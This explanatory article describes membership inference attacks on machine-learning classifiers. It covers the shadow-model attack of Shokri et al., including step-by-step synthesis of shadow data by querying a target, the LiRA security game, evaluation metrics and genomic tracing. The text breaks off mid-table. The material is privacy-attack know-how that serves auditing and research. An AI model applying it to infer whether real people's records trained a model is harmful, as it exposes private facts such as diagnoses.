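# Membership inference attacks: the shadow-model and likelihood-ratio methods and what they achieve

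## What does a membership inference attack try to find out, and how is its success measured?

A membership inference attack is a procedure for guessing whether a given record, such as a hospital stay, a year of purchases or a photograph, was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker already has the record itself. An outsider could use such an attack to learn something private about a person. A model's owner can also run one to measure how much information the model leaks, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call this by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, had gathered more than 100 papers on the subject by September 2021. Two methods shaped this research. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the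 shadow-model attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, and Carlini and colleagues introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, in their 2021 paper.

### Classifiers, loss and the prediction vector

Both papers study attacks on classifiers, which are models that sort records into a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might identify the object in a small photograph as one of ten kinds, or use the details of a hospital stay to pick the patient's main procedure from a list of a hundred. Its full output is a prediction vector, which holds one probability per class, adding up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

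Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, using records whose correct class is known. The usual measure of error on one record is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, about 0.5 when it is 0.6, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training algorithm takes a small batch of records, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch. It usually goes through the whole training set many times.

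Training is meant to produce a model that does well on new records, but it adjusts the parameters only to lower the loss on the training records. Each training record, unlike a new one, has therefore moved the parameters towards its own correct answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that a large enough neural network, trained for long enough, will classify every training record correctly. They also cite an experiment in which standard networks learned randomly assigned labels. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can only get them right by storing them.

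A trained model tends to give the correct class a higher probability on records from its training set than on similar records from outside it. A model is overfitted if it also performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Shokri and colleagues name overfitting as a common reason for the difference in behaviour, though not the only one. However, a model can be confident about new records that are easy and unsure about training records that are unusual. An attacker who looks at a single prediction vector therefore has to guess whether the record was in the training set.

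### Why one bit can matter

Suppose researchers train a model on the clinical records of patients with one disease, perhaps to choose the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data can conclude that the person has the disease. This is true even if the model's outputs never mention the disease, because the training set contains only patients who have it. Shokri and colleagues give this example, and versions of it appear throughout the literature. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, add the examples of participants in a drug trial and patients of an abortion clinic. Membership reveals almost nothing when the training set is, for instance, a collection of stock photographs of aeroplanes.

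Shokri and colleagues ask what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population. This is easily confused with the worry that a model lets people infer private facts in general. Dwork and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of smoking. A study that links smoking to cancer reveals something about the health of every known smoker, including those who took no part in the study, and finding such links is the reason for doing research.

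Two related attacks have different goals. Model inversion uses a model's output to infer features of a hidden input or to build a typical example of a class. According to Shokri and colleagues, it works the same way whether or not a record was in the training data. Training-data extraction recovers training records the attacker did not already have, and it often uses membership inference to pick out the genuine ones from many candidates.

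### The security game

To compare attacks, researchers need to agree on a test. Carlini and colleagues define their test as a game between a challenger, who plays the model's owner, and an adversary, who plays the attacker. Cryptographers define the security of codes in the same way.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model.
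2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record at random from the training set. On the other, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, making sure that it is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record to the adversary together with its correct label, and keeps the result of the coin flip secret.
4. The adversary may send queries to the target model and may draw further records from the population. The adversary then guesses "member" or "non-member".
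5. The adversary wins if the guess is right.

An adversary who guesses blindly wins half the time, so winning more often is evidence of a leak. Yeom and colleagues set out an earlier version of this game in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), and Carlini and colleagues adapted it.

Under the rules, the adversary has the complete record and its true label, and can draw as many other records from the same population as the attack requires. Many attacks use those records to train imitations of the target, called shadow models. The adversary has only black-box access to the target, meaning it can send inputs and read outputs, like a customer using a model through a company's online service. With white-box access, the adversary also has the parameters, as when a company ships the model on people's phones. Some services return only the predicted label and no probabilities, which gives a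 black-box adversary less information.

Small changes to these rules can matter. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, collected the privacy games in the literature and found variants of the membership game that differ in details but can give substantially different results. What a result means depends largely on who picks the record in step 2. If the challenger picks at random, the game measures the average risk over the population. If someone fixes the record in advance, it measures the risk to that one person. If the adversary may choose, it measures the worst case, because a sensible adversary will choose an outlier that the model could hardly classify correctly without having trained on it. Carlini and colleagues' game picks the record at random, so a single figure for how often the adversary wins can hide a few people at much greater risk.

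### Counting hits and false alarms

In practice, researchers play the game many times, on a test set of records whose membership they already know. Most attacks give each record a score, higher for records that look more like members, and flag every record that scores above a threshold the attacker chooses. The table shows one imaginary attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members at three thresholds.

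| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 51% |
| Middle | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Lenient | 950 | 800 | 95% | 80% | 54% | 57.5% |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of members that the attack flags. At the middle threshold it is 600 out of 1,000. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attack flags, here 400 out of 1,000. Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, here 600 of the 1,000 flagged records. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses on a test set that is half members and half non-members. At the middle threshold the attack correctly flags 600 members and does not flag 600 non-members, so 1,200 of its 2,000 guesses are correct.

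Balanced accuracy corresponds to the adversary's chance of winning the game. Some papers restate it as the adversary's advantage, which is twice that chance, minus one, so a blind guess scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. The advantage for the middle row is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which is also the TPR minus the FPR.

The attacker in the strict row has an accuracy of 51%, barely better than random guessing, but about 95% of the people it labels as members are members. The middle row has the highest accuracy of the three, but 40% of the people labeled as members are not. Carlini and colleagues argue that the strict row describes the more dangerous attacker, and they prefer to report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%.

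Precision also depends on the prior, the share of members among the records that the attacker tests. The table uses a prior of one half, which suits the game but few real situations. If the attacker instead tests 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members at the middle threshold, the attack still flags 600 members but also flags 39,600 non-members, and precision drops from 60% to about 1.5%. At the strict threshold, the attack flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so precision also falls, but only to about 17%. The TPR and FPR do not change with the prior. Carlini and colleagues prefer them to precision for this reason, since an evaluator often does not know how common members are.

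The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the strictest setting to the most lenient. An attack that guesses at random traces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Connecting the points from the table's three rows and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.63.

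### Older attacks on published statistics

Shokri and colleagues describe their problem as essentially the same as one already known: telling whether a person's data is in a pool when only statistics about the pool are public. The best-known attack of that kind came from genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (2008), Homer, Szelinger and colleagues set out to help forensic laboratories detect one person's DNA in a sample from many people.

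Their method looks at positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each one, it compares the person's own value (0, 0.5 or 1, for none, one or two copies of a given variant) with the variant's frequency in the mixture and in a reference population of similar ancestry. Suppose a person has two copies, and the variant's frequency is 0.30 in the reference population and 0.32 in the mixture. The person's value of 1 is 0.70 away from the population and 0.68 away from the mixture, so this position counts 0.02 towards presence in the mixture. Chance alone can produce such a gap at one position, but the microarrays in the study measured around 500,000, and a slight average tendency towards presence across that many is very strong evidence. In laboratory mixtures of more than 40 people, Homer and colleagues identified every contributor with no false positives. Two-person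 mixtures produced false positives for close relatives of the contributors.

Genome studies routinely published this kind of frequency table, partly because everyone assumed that pooling hid the participants. Homer and colleagues warned that it did not. On 25 August 2008, four days before their paper appeared, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed the aggregate files of individual studies from the public part of its databases, and it explained the change in a fact sheet the same week (NIH, 2008). It reopened the files for most studies ten years later, with extra protection for sensitive cases such as isolated populations or stigmatising traits. By then, NIH knew of no reported case of anyone being matched to a study in this way, apart from the research that showed it could be done, according to *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018). The lack of cases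 is some reassurance that people rarely try the attack, but little evidence about whether it would work.

Theorists studied the problem under the name "tracing", borrowed from the cryptographic problem of finding out who leaked a secret key. Dwork and colleagues describe a formal model from 2009 that has much the same structure as the later game. The attacker has one person's data, the published averages and some reference samples, and must say whether that person is IN or OUT of the dataset. If the averages are exact, the attacker can be right nearly every time once the number of published attributes is roughly proportional to the number of people in the dataset. Adding noise makes the attack harder, but it still works with a surprising amount of noise. A medical study that publishes averages for half a million genetic positions from a few hundred participants is therefore very vulnerable.

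*Revisiting Assumptions for Membership Inference on Summary Statistics*, a 2026 paper by Berrang, Ryan and Wooldridge, describes a weakness in how researchers test such attacks. They ran the standard attacks on published averages of microRNA levels, which are molecular measurements that shift with many illnesses. They compared 19 groups of patients who shared a disease with random groups of the same size. The AUC was about 0.10 higher for the disease groups, and the gap in TPR at an FPR of 1% was almost three times as large. The attacks also often flagged people who had the disease but had not taken part in the study. Part of what looked like detecting members was therefore detecting the illness, as in the smoking-and-cancer example. The security game guards against this by drawing the non-member from the same population as the training set. If everyone in the training set has one disease,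 the non-member has it too, and an attack that only recognises the disease wins half the time.

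## How does the shadow-model attack of Shokri et al. work?

In the security game, the attacker has one prediction vector from the target model and must decide whether it looks like the output for a member or a non-member of the training set. Given a few thousand prediction vectors labelled "member" or "non-member", the attacker could train an ordinary classifier to separate them. The attacker can collect prediction vectors by querying the target with any number of records, but the outputs do not show which records were in the training set, and the attacker has no list of members from which to label them.

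In the attack of Shokri et al., the attacker trains several "shadow models" to do the same job as the target. The attacker chooses their training data, and so knows exactly which records each one trained on. The attacker studies how the shadow models respond to their own training records and applies the findings to the target. This only works if the target behaves like the shadow models. Shokri et al. assume that models built by the same service on fairly similar data behave similarly, and they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

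### The attack step by step

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data. From these the attacker draws a training set for each shadow model, and a second set of equal size that the shadow model will not see during training.
2. The attacker trains each shadow model on its training set, in the same way as the owner trained the target, as far as the attacker can manage that.
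3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the resulting prediction vectors "in". The attacker then queries it with the unseen records and labels those vectors "out".
4. The attacker pools the labelled vectors from all the shadow models and sorts them by the true class of the record. For each class, the attacker trains one attack model, a classifier that takes a prediction vector and answers "in" or "out".
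5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the output to the attack model for that record's true class.

One of the datasets held the shopping histories of 197,324 customers. Each record had 600 yes-or-no features, each showing whether the customer had bought a particular product. Shokri and colleagues clustered the customers into 100 shopping styles and trained the target on 10,000 records to predict a customer's style. They used 20 shadow models, each with 10,000 training records and 10,000 unseen ones. This gave 400,000 labelled vectors, an average of 4,000 for each of the 100 attack models.

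With these numbers, the shadow models' datasets had to overlap with one another. None of them overlapped with the target's data, so no shadow model trained on the records under attack. An attack model therefore learns what outputs for members of a class generally look like, but not whether a particular record is easy or difficult to classify.

The number of shadow models ranged from 10 for a dataset of Texas hospital stays to 100 for small photographs. More shadow models give the attack models more examples to learn from, and Shokri and colleagues expected them to make the attack more accurate but also to require more computation. Other researchers soon questioned whether the attack needed so many shadow models, or any.

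Most of the attack models were neural networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units. Telling "in" from "out" is a standard two-class problem, so any classifier will do, and in some experiments Shokri and colleagues had Google's model-building service train the attack models too. A simpler attack flags a record as a member if the target model's probability for the correct class is above a cut-off. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) mostly use this rule in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* and point out that an attacker can find the cut-off with shadow models.

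A shadow model is the same kind of model as the target and is trained on the same kind of data, but it isn't trained to reproduce the target's answers. Papers often say that shadow models "imitate" the target, which slightly overstates the similarity. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) criticises standard shadow training because the attacker can query the target but makes no use of it while training. It instead proposes training the extra models to match the target's behaviour.

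### One record from start to finish

Suppose a retailer has a model that classifies customers by shopping style as bargain hunters, families or gourmets. An attacker has the purchase history of Maya, a customer whose true class is "families", and wants to know whether the retailer trained the model on it.

The attacker trains four shadow models, each on 3,000 customers from a similar shop, and keeps another 3,000 unseen customers for each. Querying all four with both groups gives 12,000 vectors labelled "in" and 12,000 labelled "out". If the three styles are equally common, each attack model gets 4,000 of each kind. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an attack model only checks whether the probability for the true class is at least 0.9. The shadow models' vectors then divide like this:

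| True class | "In" vectors at 0.9 or above | "Out" vectors at 0.9 or above | Share of these that are "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunters | 3,800 | 3,600 | 51% |
| Families | 2,800 | 1,200 | 70% |
| Gourmets | 2,000 | 200 | 91% |

The attacker now sends Maya's record to the retailer's model, which returns 0.04 for bargain hunters, 0.93 for families and 0.03 for gourmets. The attacker looks up the row for families. Of the shadow vectors that scored this high, 70% came from training records, so the attack classifies Maya's record as a "member". If the model had returned only 0.40 for families, the attacker would have looked at the remaining vectors in that class. Of those, 1,200 are "in" and 2,800 are "out", so the attack would have classified her record as a "non-member".

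The table also shows why there is one attack model per class. Bargain hunters are easy to recognise, so the shadow models are confident about nearly all of them, and a probability of 0.93 is almost no evidence of membership. Gourmets are hard to recognise, and the shadow models are rarely that confident about one they have not trained on. A single attack model that ignored the class would combine the three rows, so it would overestimate the chance of membership for bargain hunters and underestimate it for gourmets.

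A real attack model uses the whole vector, including how the remaining 7% is spread over the other classes, and it learns its own boundaries. The 70% is also based on a prior of one half, because the attacker built the shadow data with equal numbers of "in" and "out" records. It would be lower if members were rarer.

### Where the shadow data comes from

The attacker needs data similar to the target's training data. The security game of Carlini and colleagues provides this data, but a real attacker may not be able to get it. A hospital's patient records, for example, may have no public equivalent. Shokri and colleagues offer three ways around this problem. Each produced a working attack, though generally a less precise one than an attack using real data from the same population.

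#### Synthesis from the target model

The first way needs no data at all, only the format of a record and access to the target. The idea is that a record to which the target gives a high probability for some class probably resembles the training records of that class. The attacker searches for such records by trial and error, a procedure known as hill climbing. On the purchase data, the search for one synthetic record of a chosen class ran as follows:

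1. Start with a random record, drawing every feature uniformly from its possible values. Set *k*, the number of features to change at a time, to 128.
2. Query the target with the record and read the probability it gives to the chosen class.
3. If that probability is higher than the best so far, accept the record as the new starting point. If not, reject it. After ten rejections in a row, halve *k*, but never go below 4.
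4. If the target puts an accepted record in the chosen class with a probability above 0.2, add the record to the synthetic dataset with a chance equal to that probability, and stop.
5. Otherwise, change *k* randomly chosen features of the last accepted record and go back to step 2. Give up after a fixed number of rounds.

Halving *k* makes the search take smaller steps as it nears a promising record. At first each proposal flips 128 of the 600 features, about a fifth of the record, which helps the search leave a poor starting point. Later, a change that large would almost always make the record worse, so the search ends up flipping four features at a time.

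The 0.2 threshold is 20 times the 0.01 that each of the target's 100 classes would get under an even spread. The records that Shokri and colleagues kept had an average probability of 0.24, just above the threshold. A record at that level has roughly a one in four chance of selection in step 4. If it is not selected, the search continues from the same record towards a higher probability.

Shokri and colleagues generated 30,000 synthetic records and trained eight shadow models on them. Each record took 156 queries on average, or almost 4.7 million in total. Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) object in *ML-Leaks* that this would be expensive if the service charges per query, and that so many queries could alert the provider, which might block the attacker before the dataset is complete.

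Shokri and colleagues argue that choosing synthetic records for the target's high confidence in them doesn't teach the attack model merely to recognise confident predictions. The "in" and "out" records come from the same synthetic pool, so high confidence under the target is common to both groups and can't separate them. The attack model has to learn to distinguish records that a shadow model trained on from equally plausible records that it didn't train on.

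Shokri and colleagues also warn that the search may take too long to find records that the target model classifies confidently when the inputs are high-resolution images and the classification task is complex. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values, and almost none of the possible combinations form a recognisable picture. Randomly changing an image of noise gives more noise, so the search has little to guide it. Even in the purchase data, the search had great difficulty generating records for rare classes. The target model had seen fewer than 30 examples of some shopping styles and did not confidently assign any region of the space of records to them.

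It is less clear how well the method handles tables of numbers and categories. The algorithm Shokri and colleagues wrote covers them by drawing new values for the chosen features instead of flipping them. But Salem and colleagues report, after checking with Shokri and colleagues, that the method is efficient enough only for yes-or-no features. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes a version of the method. Programmers often store a category such as blood group as several columns, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the rest. According to the documentation of the toolbox's *art.attacks.inference.membership_inference* module, the default is to fill each column with a random number between 0 and 1, so a synthetic patient gets a fraction of every blood group. Users with such data must write their own function for generating and changing records.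 The toolbox also restarts from a new random record when a search fails, up to six times by default.

#### Sampling from published statistics

The second way uses population statistics. The attacker may know the features' marginal distributions, meaning how common each feature is, for example that 30% of customers buy bread and 10% buy nappies. To create a synthetic customer, the attacker draws each feature independently according to its frequency. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 purchase records this way and trained 20 shadow models on them. The attacker doesn't query the target at this stage, and later needs only one query for each record under attack.

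Drawing each feature separately loses the correlations between them. If 10% of customers buy nappies and 10% buy baby wipes, about 1% of the synthetic customers buy both, but the figure in a real shop would be far higher because the same parents buy both. Shadow models trained on such unrealistic customers still produce attack models that are useful on real ones, which is a little surprising. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, suggest preserving some correlations when the attacker has the statistics for them, such as how often two diseases occur together.

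Truex and colleagues also describe a way to get more records from a limited number of queries. The attacker finds one record that the target classifies with confidence, draws many more from a small region around it, and gives them all the same class. These records are near-copies of one another, so they are presumably less varied than records found by separate searches.

#### Noisy versions of real data

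In the third scenario, the attacker has real records that are similar to the target's training data but partly inaccurate. Shokri and colleagues simulated this with location data that people in Bangkok had shared on the social network Foursquare. Each record had 446 yes-or-no features for the areas and types of place a person had visited. The researchers randomly flipped 10% or 20% of the features in records from outside the target's training set, then trained the shadow models on the altered records. With 10% flipped, or about 45 features per person, the attack worked nearly as well as it did with unaltered records.

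Random flips are a fairly weak test of how the attack copes with inaccurate data, though. They affect every kind of record equally, and the errors partly cancel out over thousands of people. An attacker's data is more likely to be skewed in one direction, for example because it comes from a different city or from healthier patients.

### What the attacker has to know

Shokri and colleagues assume that the attacker can train models the way the owner did. For neural networks they trained themselves, they assume the attacker knows the target's type and structure. They also attacked models built by Google and Amazon, which let customers upload a dataset and get back a model that they could query but not inspect. Nobody outside the companies knew what kind of model the services chose, but the attacker did not need to know, because anyone could upload shadow data to the same service and get models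 built the same way. Google shut down its service, the Prediction API, on 30 April 2018, but the method works with any service that builds models for the public.

How much a mismatch between the shadow and target models weakens the attack depends on its size. Salem and colleagues tested a reduced form of the attack, with a single shadow model, on their own version of the 100-class purchase data. The attack reached a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.86 when the shadow model had the target's settings. With half the target's hidden units, batch size and regularisation, the figures were 0.86 and 0.83, and with twice the target's settings they were 0.82 and 0.80. Using a different kind of model, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) against a neural network, gave results they call "not very promising". Training one model of each common kind on the same shadow data and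 pooling all the labelled vectors recovered most of the loss. Truex and colleagues, who worked with simpler models such as decision trees, also found that the attacker's models need not be of the same type as the target.

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports a test in which the shadow models differed from the target in architecture, training algorithm and the share of the data used for training (50%, against 35% for the target). Every attack in the comparison got worse. Researchers still usually assume that the shadow models closely match the target. According to *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), attackers in the literature often train shadow models with the target's architecture on a similar dataset. The toolbox's documentation also advises using a template "as similar as possible to the target model".

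The attacker's data must also resemble the target's training data, and the attack can fail if it doesn't. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (Thaker, Kale and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a company trained a model on images of child sexual abuse. The auditor can't legally collect such images, so the shadow models can't be trained on that class. In Shokri and colleagues' attack, the auditor would have no vectors to train the attack model for that class. Later attacks that compare the target directly with shadow models also fail, because a shadow model trained without a class gives it a probability of zero. Any confidence the target assigns to that class then looks like a sign of membership, which leads to many false alarms.

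Thaker and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs they grouped into 20 broad categories. They removed one category at a time from the attacker's data and ran LiRA on records from the missing category. At an FPR of 1%, LiRA flagged an average of 1.4% of the members, compared with 1% for random guessing. A method without shadow models flagged 3.8%. It uses the target's outputs on non-members to learn how high a score each record needs to be flagged. An auditor using this method would still miss the great majority of the members.

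The attack also assumes that the attacker sees the target's full prediction vector and knows the record's true class, which determines the attack model to use. A service that returns only the top class weakens the attack but does not entirely stop it. The true class may be easy to know when it is a customer's shopping style or the main object in a photograph, but Salem and colleagues note that it can be hard to know in biomedical settings, where it might be a diagnosis. Their own attack does not need the label because it uses one attack model for all classes and gives it only the three highest probabilities, in descending order and without class names.

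## What did Shokri et al. find, and what do their headline figures mean?

Shokri and colleagues ran the shadow-model attack against models trained with Google's Prediction API, with Amazon ML, and on their own machines. Google's service gave customers no settings to configure. Amazon's let them cap the number of passes over the training data and set the amount of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting. On their own machines, the researchers trained neural networks and varied the settings to see how the attack responded.

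Shokri et al. used data from six sources. The location and purchase records came without classes, so the researchers created them by clustering similar people.

| Data | What the target predicts | Classes | Target's training records | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 2 | 10,000 | 20 |
| MNIST | Which digit someone wrote by hand | 10 | 10,000 | 50 |
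| CIFAR-10 | The object in a small photograph | 10 | 2,500 to 15,000 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | The object in a small photograph | 100 | 4,600 to 29,540 | 100 |
| Foursquare locations | The type of visitor a person is | 30 | 1,200 or 1,600 (the paper gives both) | 60 |
| Purchases | A customer's shopping style | 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Texas hospital stays | The patient's main procedure | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |

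Every test used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 0.5. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) object in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* that an attacker in practice would usually face far fewer members than non-members. Precision would then be lower. Shokri and colleagues mostly report precision and recall for each class separately, because the attack did much better on some classes than on others.

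### Results on the models Google built

Precision ranged from chance level to 0.935 across the models that Google's service built. In the table, training accuracy is the share of training records that the target model classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the share of new records that it classifies correctly.

| Data | Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
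| Adult | 2 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Locations | 30 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Purchases | 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

On the purchase data with 100 shopping styles, the attack's recall was close to 1. An attack with that recall and a precision of 0.935, given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, flags nearly all the members and about 70 of the non-members. The target model made almost no mistakes on the customers in its training data but misclassified about a third of other customers.

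The attack failed on the Adult and MNIST data. The Adult model performed almost equally well on training records and new ones. It also had only two classes, and because their probabilities add up to 1, they amount to a single number, which gives the attack model very little information. Shokri and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the small number of classes and the lack of variety within each one, since most handwritten sevens look alike.

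The hospital result is modest but in some ways more worrying. The attack beat chance even though the target classified only two thirds of its own training records correctly, and so was far from memorizing them all. Precision also varied widely across the 100 procedures, exceeding 0.7 for half of them and 0.85 for more than 20. The records list diagnoses such as schizophrenia, which patients have good reason to keep private.

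On the location data, the attack had a precision of 0.678 and a recall of 0.98. To reach both figures, it must have flagged many non-members as members, about 47% of them according to Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. When the researchers added noise to the shadow data, precision fell to 0.666 with 10% of the features flipped and to 0.613 with 20% flipped.

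### Results on small photographs

Shokri and colleagues trained the CIFAR models themselves, using a standard image network with two convolutional layers, and repeated the attack at four training-set sizes. As the CIFAR-10 training set grew from 2,500 to 15,000 photographs, the median precision across classes fell from 0.78 to 0.74, 0.72 and then 0.71. For CIFAR-100, it was about 1 at the two smallest sizes, 0.98 at the third and 0.97 at the largest, which had 29,540 photographs. Recall was almost 1 throughout.

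The precision of 0.97 comes from attacking models that performed poorly on new data. The CIFAR-100 model with the most training data had a test accuracy of 0.2, and the corresponding CIFAR-10 model had a test accuracy of 0.6. Shokri and colleagues call these accuracies low and the models heavily overfitted. Jebreel and colleagues compare them with the best published accuracies, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 and 99.5% for CIFAR-10, and argue that nobody would deploy such weak models, so attacks on them reveal little about practical risk. They also calculate that the attack's precision would drop from 97% to about 78% if only one in ten tested records were a member.

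The weak targets were normal at the time. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) note that earlier work had almost exclusively studied small datasets on which models overfit badly. They kept the same training-set sizes to compare attacks in a setting where attacks were known to work.

### Have others got the same results?

Salem and colleagues ran the original code with 10 shadow models on their own CIFAR-100 model and got a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Their own attack scored 0.95 on both measures with a single shadow model. Raising the number of shadow models from 1 to 10 made no significant difference to their attack on the four datasets they tried, although Shokri and colleagues had expected more shadow models to help.

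Salem and colleagues also attacked Google's service before it shut down. On the purchase data with 100 classes, they reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89, close to the original result. On the location data, their precision was 0.89 and their recall 0.86, compared with 0.678 and 0.98 in the original. Their attack and data split both differed from the original, so it is hard to say which caused the change. Jayaraman and colleagues found a precision of about 0.67 on a similar purchase dataset. The broad finding that overfitted classifiers leak membership has held up well, but the precision depends a lot on the details of the experiment.

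Nobody can exactly repeat the experiments on the commercial services. Google closed its service in 2018, and Amazon no longer accepts new users to its service, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning*. Salem and colleagues left out the hospital data because they did not have enough information about how to prepare it.

### The figures in the introduction

Shokri et al. give four headline figures for accuracy in their introduction, though none is accuracy in the usual sense. For purchase data with default settings, they report a "median accuracy" of 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. They also report 90% accuracy against Google's models when they used only synthetic data for the shadow models, and over 70% for the hospital data.

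The 94% and 74% are median precisions across the 100 shopping styles, with precision calculated separately for each style. Calling these figures "accuracy" understates the attack's performance, because recall was close to 1. If an attack is tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, flags every member and has a precision of 0.74, it wrongly flags 0.26/0.74, or about 35%, of the non-members. It is therefore right about all of the members and 65% of the non-members, a balanced accuracy of about 82%. The same calculation turns a precision of 0.94 into a balanced accuracy of about 97%.

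The 90% "accuracy" reported for the attack with synthetic data is a precision of 0.896, and calling it accuracy makes the attack look stronger than it was. Most of the records it labeled as members were members, but its recall was only 0.526, so it missed almost half of the members. Its balanced accuracy works out at about 73%. With the records that Shokri and colleagues sampled from published statistics, precision was lower, at 0.795, but recall was 0.991, for a balanced accuracy of about 87%.

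| Shadow data (purchases, 100 classes, Google) | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.935 | 0.994 | 96% |
| Sampled from published statistics | 0.795 | 0.991 | 87% |
| Synthesised by querying the target | 0.896 | 0.526 | 73% |

An attacker who wants to be sure about a few people would prefer the synthesised records to the sampled ones, which better suit an attacker who wants to miss nobody. With the synthesised records, however, the attack's precision was below 0.1 for a few rare shopping styles.

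The overall precision on the hospital data was 0.657, so the claim of over 70% doesn't hold for that figure. It does fit the median class, since half of the procedures had a precision above 0.7. The median gives every procedure equal weight, however rare, while the overall figure gives every record equal weight, so the two can easily differ when the attack does better on rare classes, as it generally did.

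### Number of classes and records per class

The purchase data best isolates the effect of the number of classes, because the customers and their 600 features stay the same and only the clustering changes. The attack's precision rose from 0.505 with two classes to 0.935 with 100. Shokri and colleagues give two reasons. With more classes, the prediction vector is longer, so the attacker has more numbers to examine. The model also has to learn more distinctive features of its training records to separate the classes, so it retains more information about them.

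Other things change along with the number of classes, though. With two styles, the 10,000 training customers average 5,000 per style, but with 100 styles they average only 100. The gap between training and test accuracy also grows, from 0.015 to 0.340. Comparing datasets with similar gaps helps a little. The hospital model (gap 0.151, 100 classes) leaked more than the purchase model with 10 classes (gap 0.133), with a precision of 0.657 against 0.550. The purchase model with 50 classes also leaked more than the location model with 30, at 0.860 against 0.678, although its gap was slightly smaller. Both results are consistent with the number of classes mattering in its own right, but the datasets differ in too many ways for two comparisons to establish this. Salem and colleagues saw the same pattern across the five purchase tasks and between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

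Within a single model, precision was generally higher for classes with a smaller share of the training data. A record in a class of 30 has much more influence on what the model learns about its class than a record in a class of 3,000. Precision was also higher for classes with a larger accuracy gap. Shokri and colleagues describe the relationship with class size as the more complicated of the two, and their plots show many exceptions.

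They also examined how uncertain the target was about each record, using a quantity called normalised entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of classes and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives to class *i*. The result is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class and 1 when it spreads it evenly across all classes. Members and non-members differed visibly in this uncertainty and in how often the target classified them correctly where the attack succeeded, but the two groups largely overlapped where it failed.

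### Why overfitting is not the whole explanation

Shokri and colleagues' main evidence that leakage has causes besides overfitting is a comparison of models that different services trained on the same 10,000 purchase records, sorted into 100 classes.

| Service and settings | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Median precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.343 | 0.94 |
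| Amazon, 100 passes, penalty 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.84 |
| Amazon, 10 passes, penalty 0.000001 (default) | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.74 |

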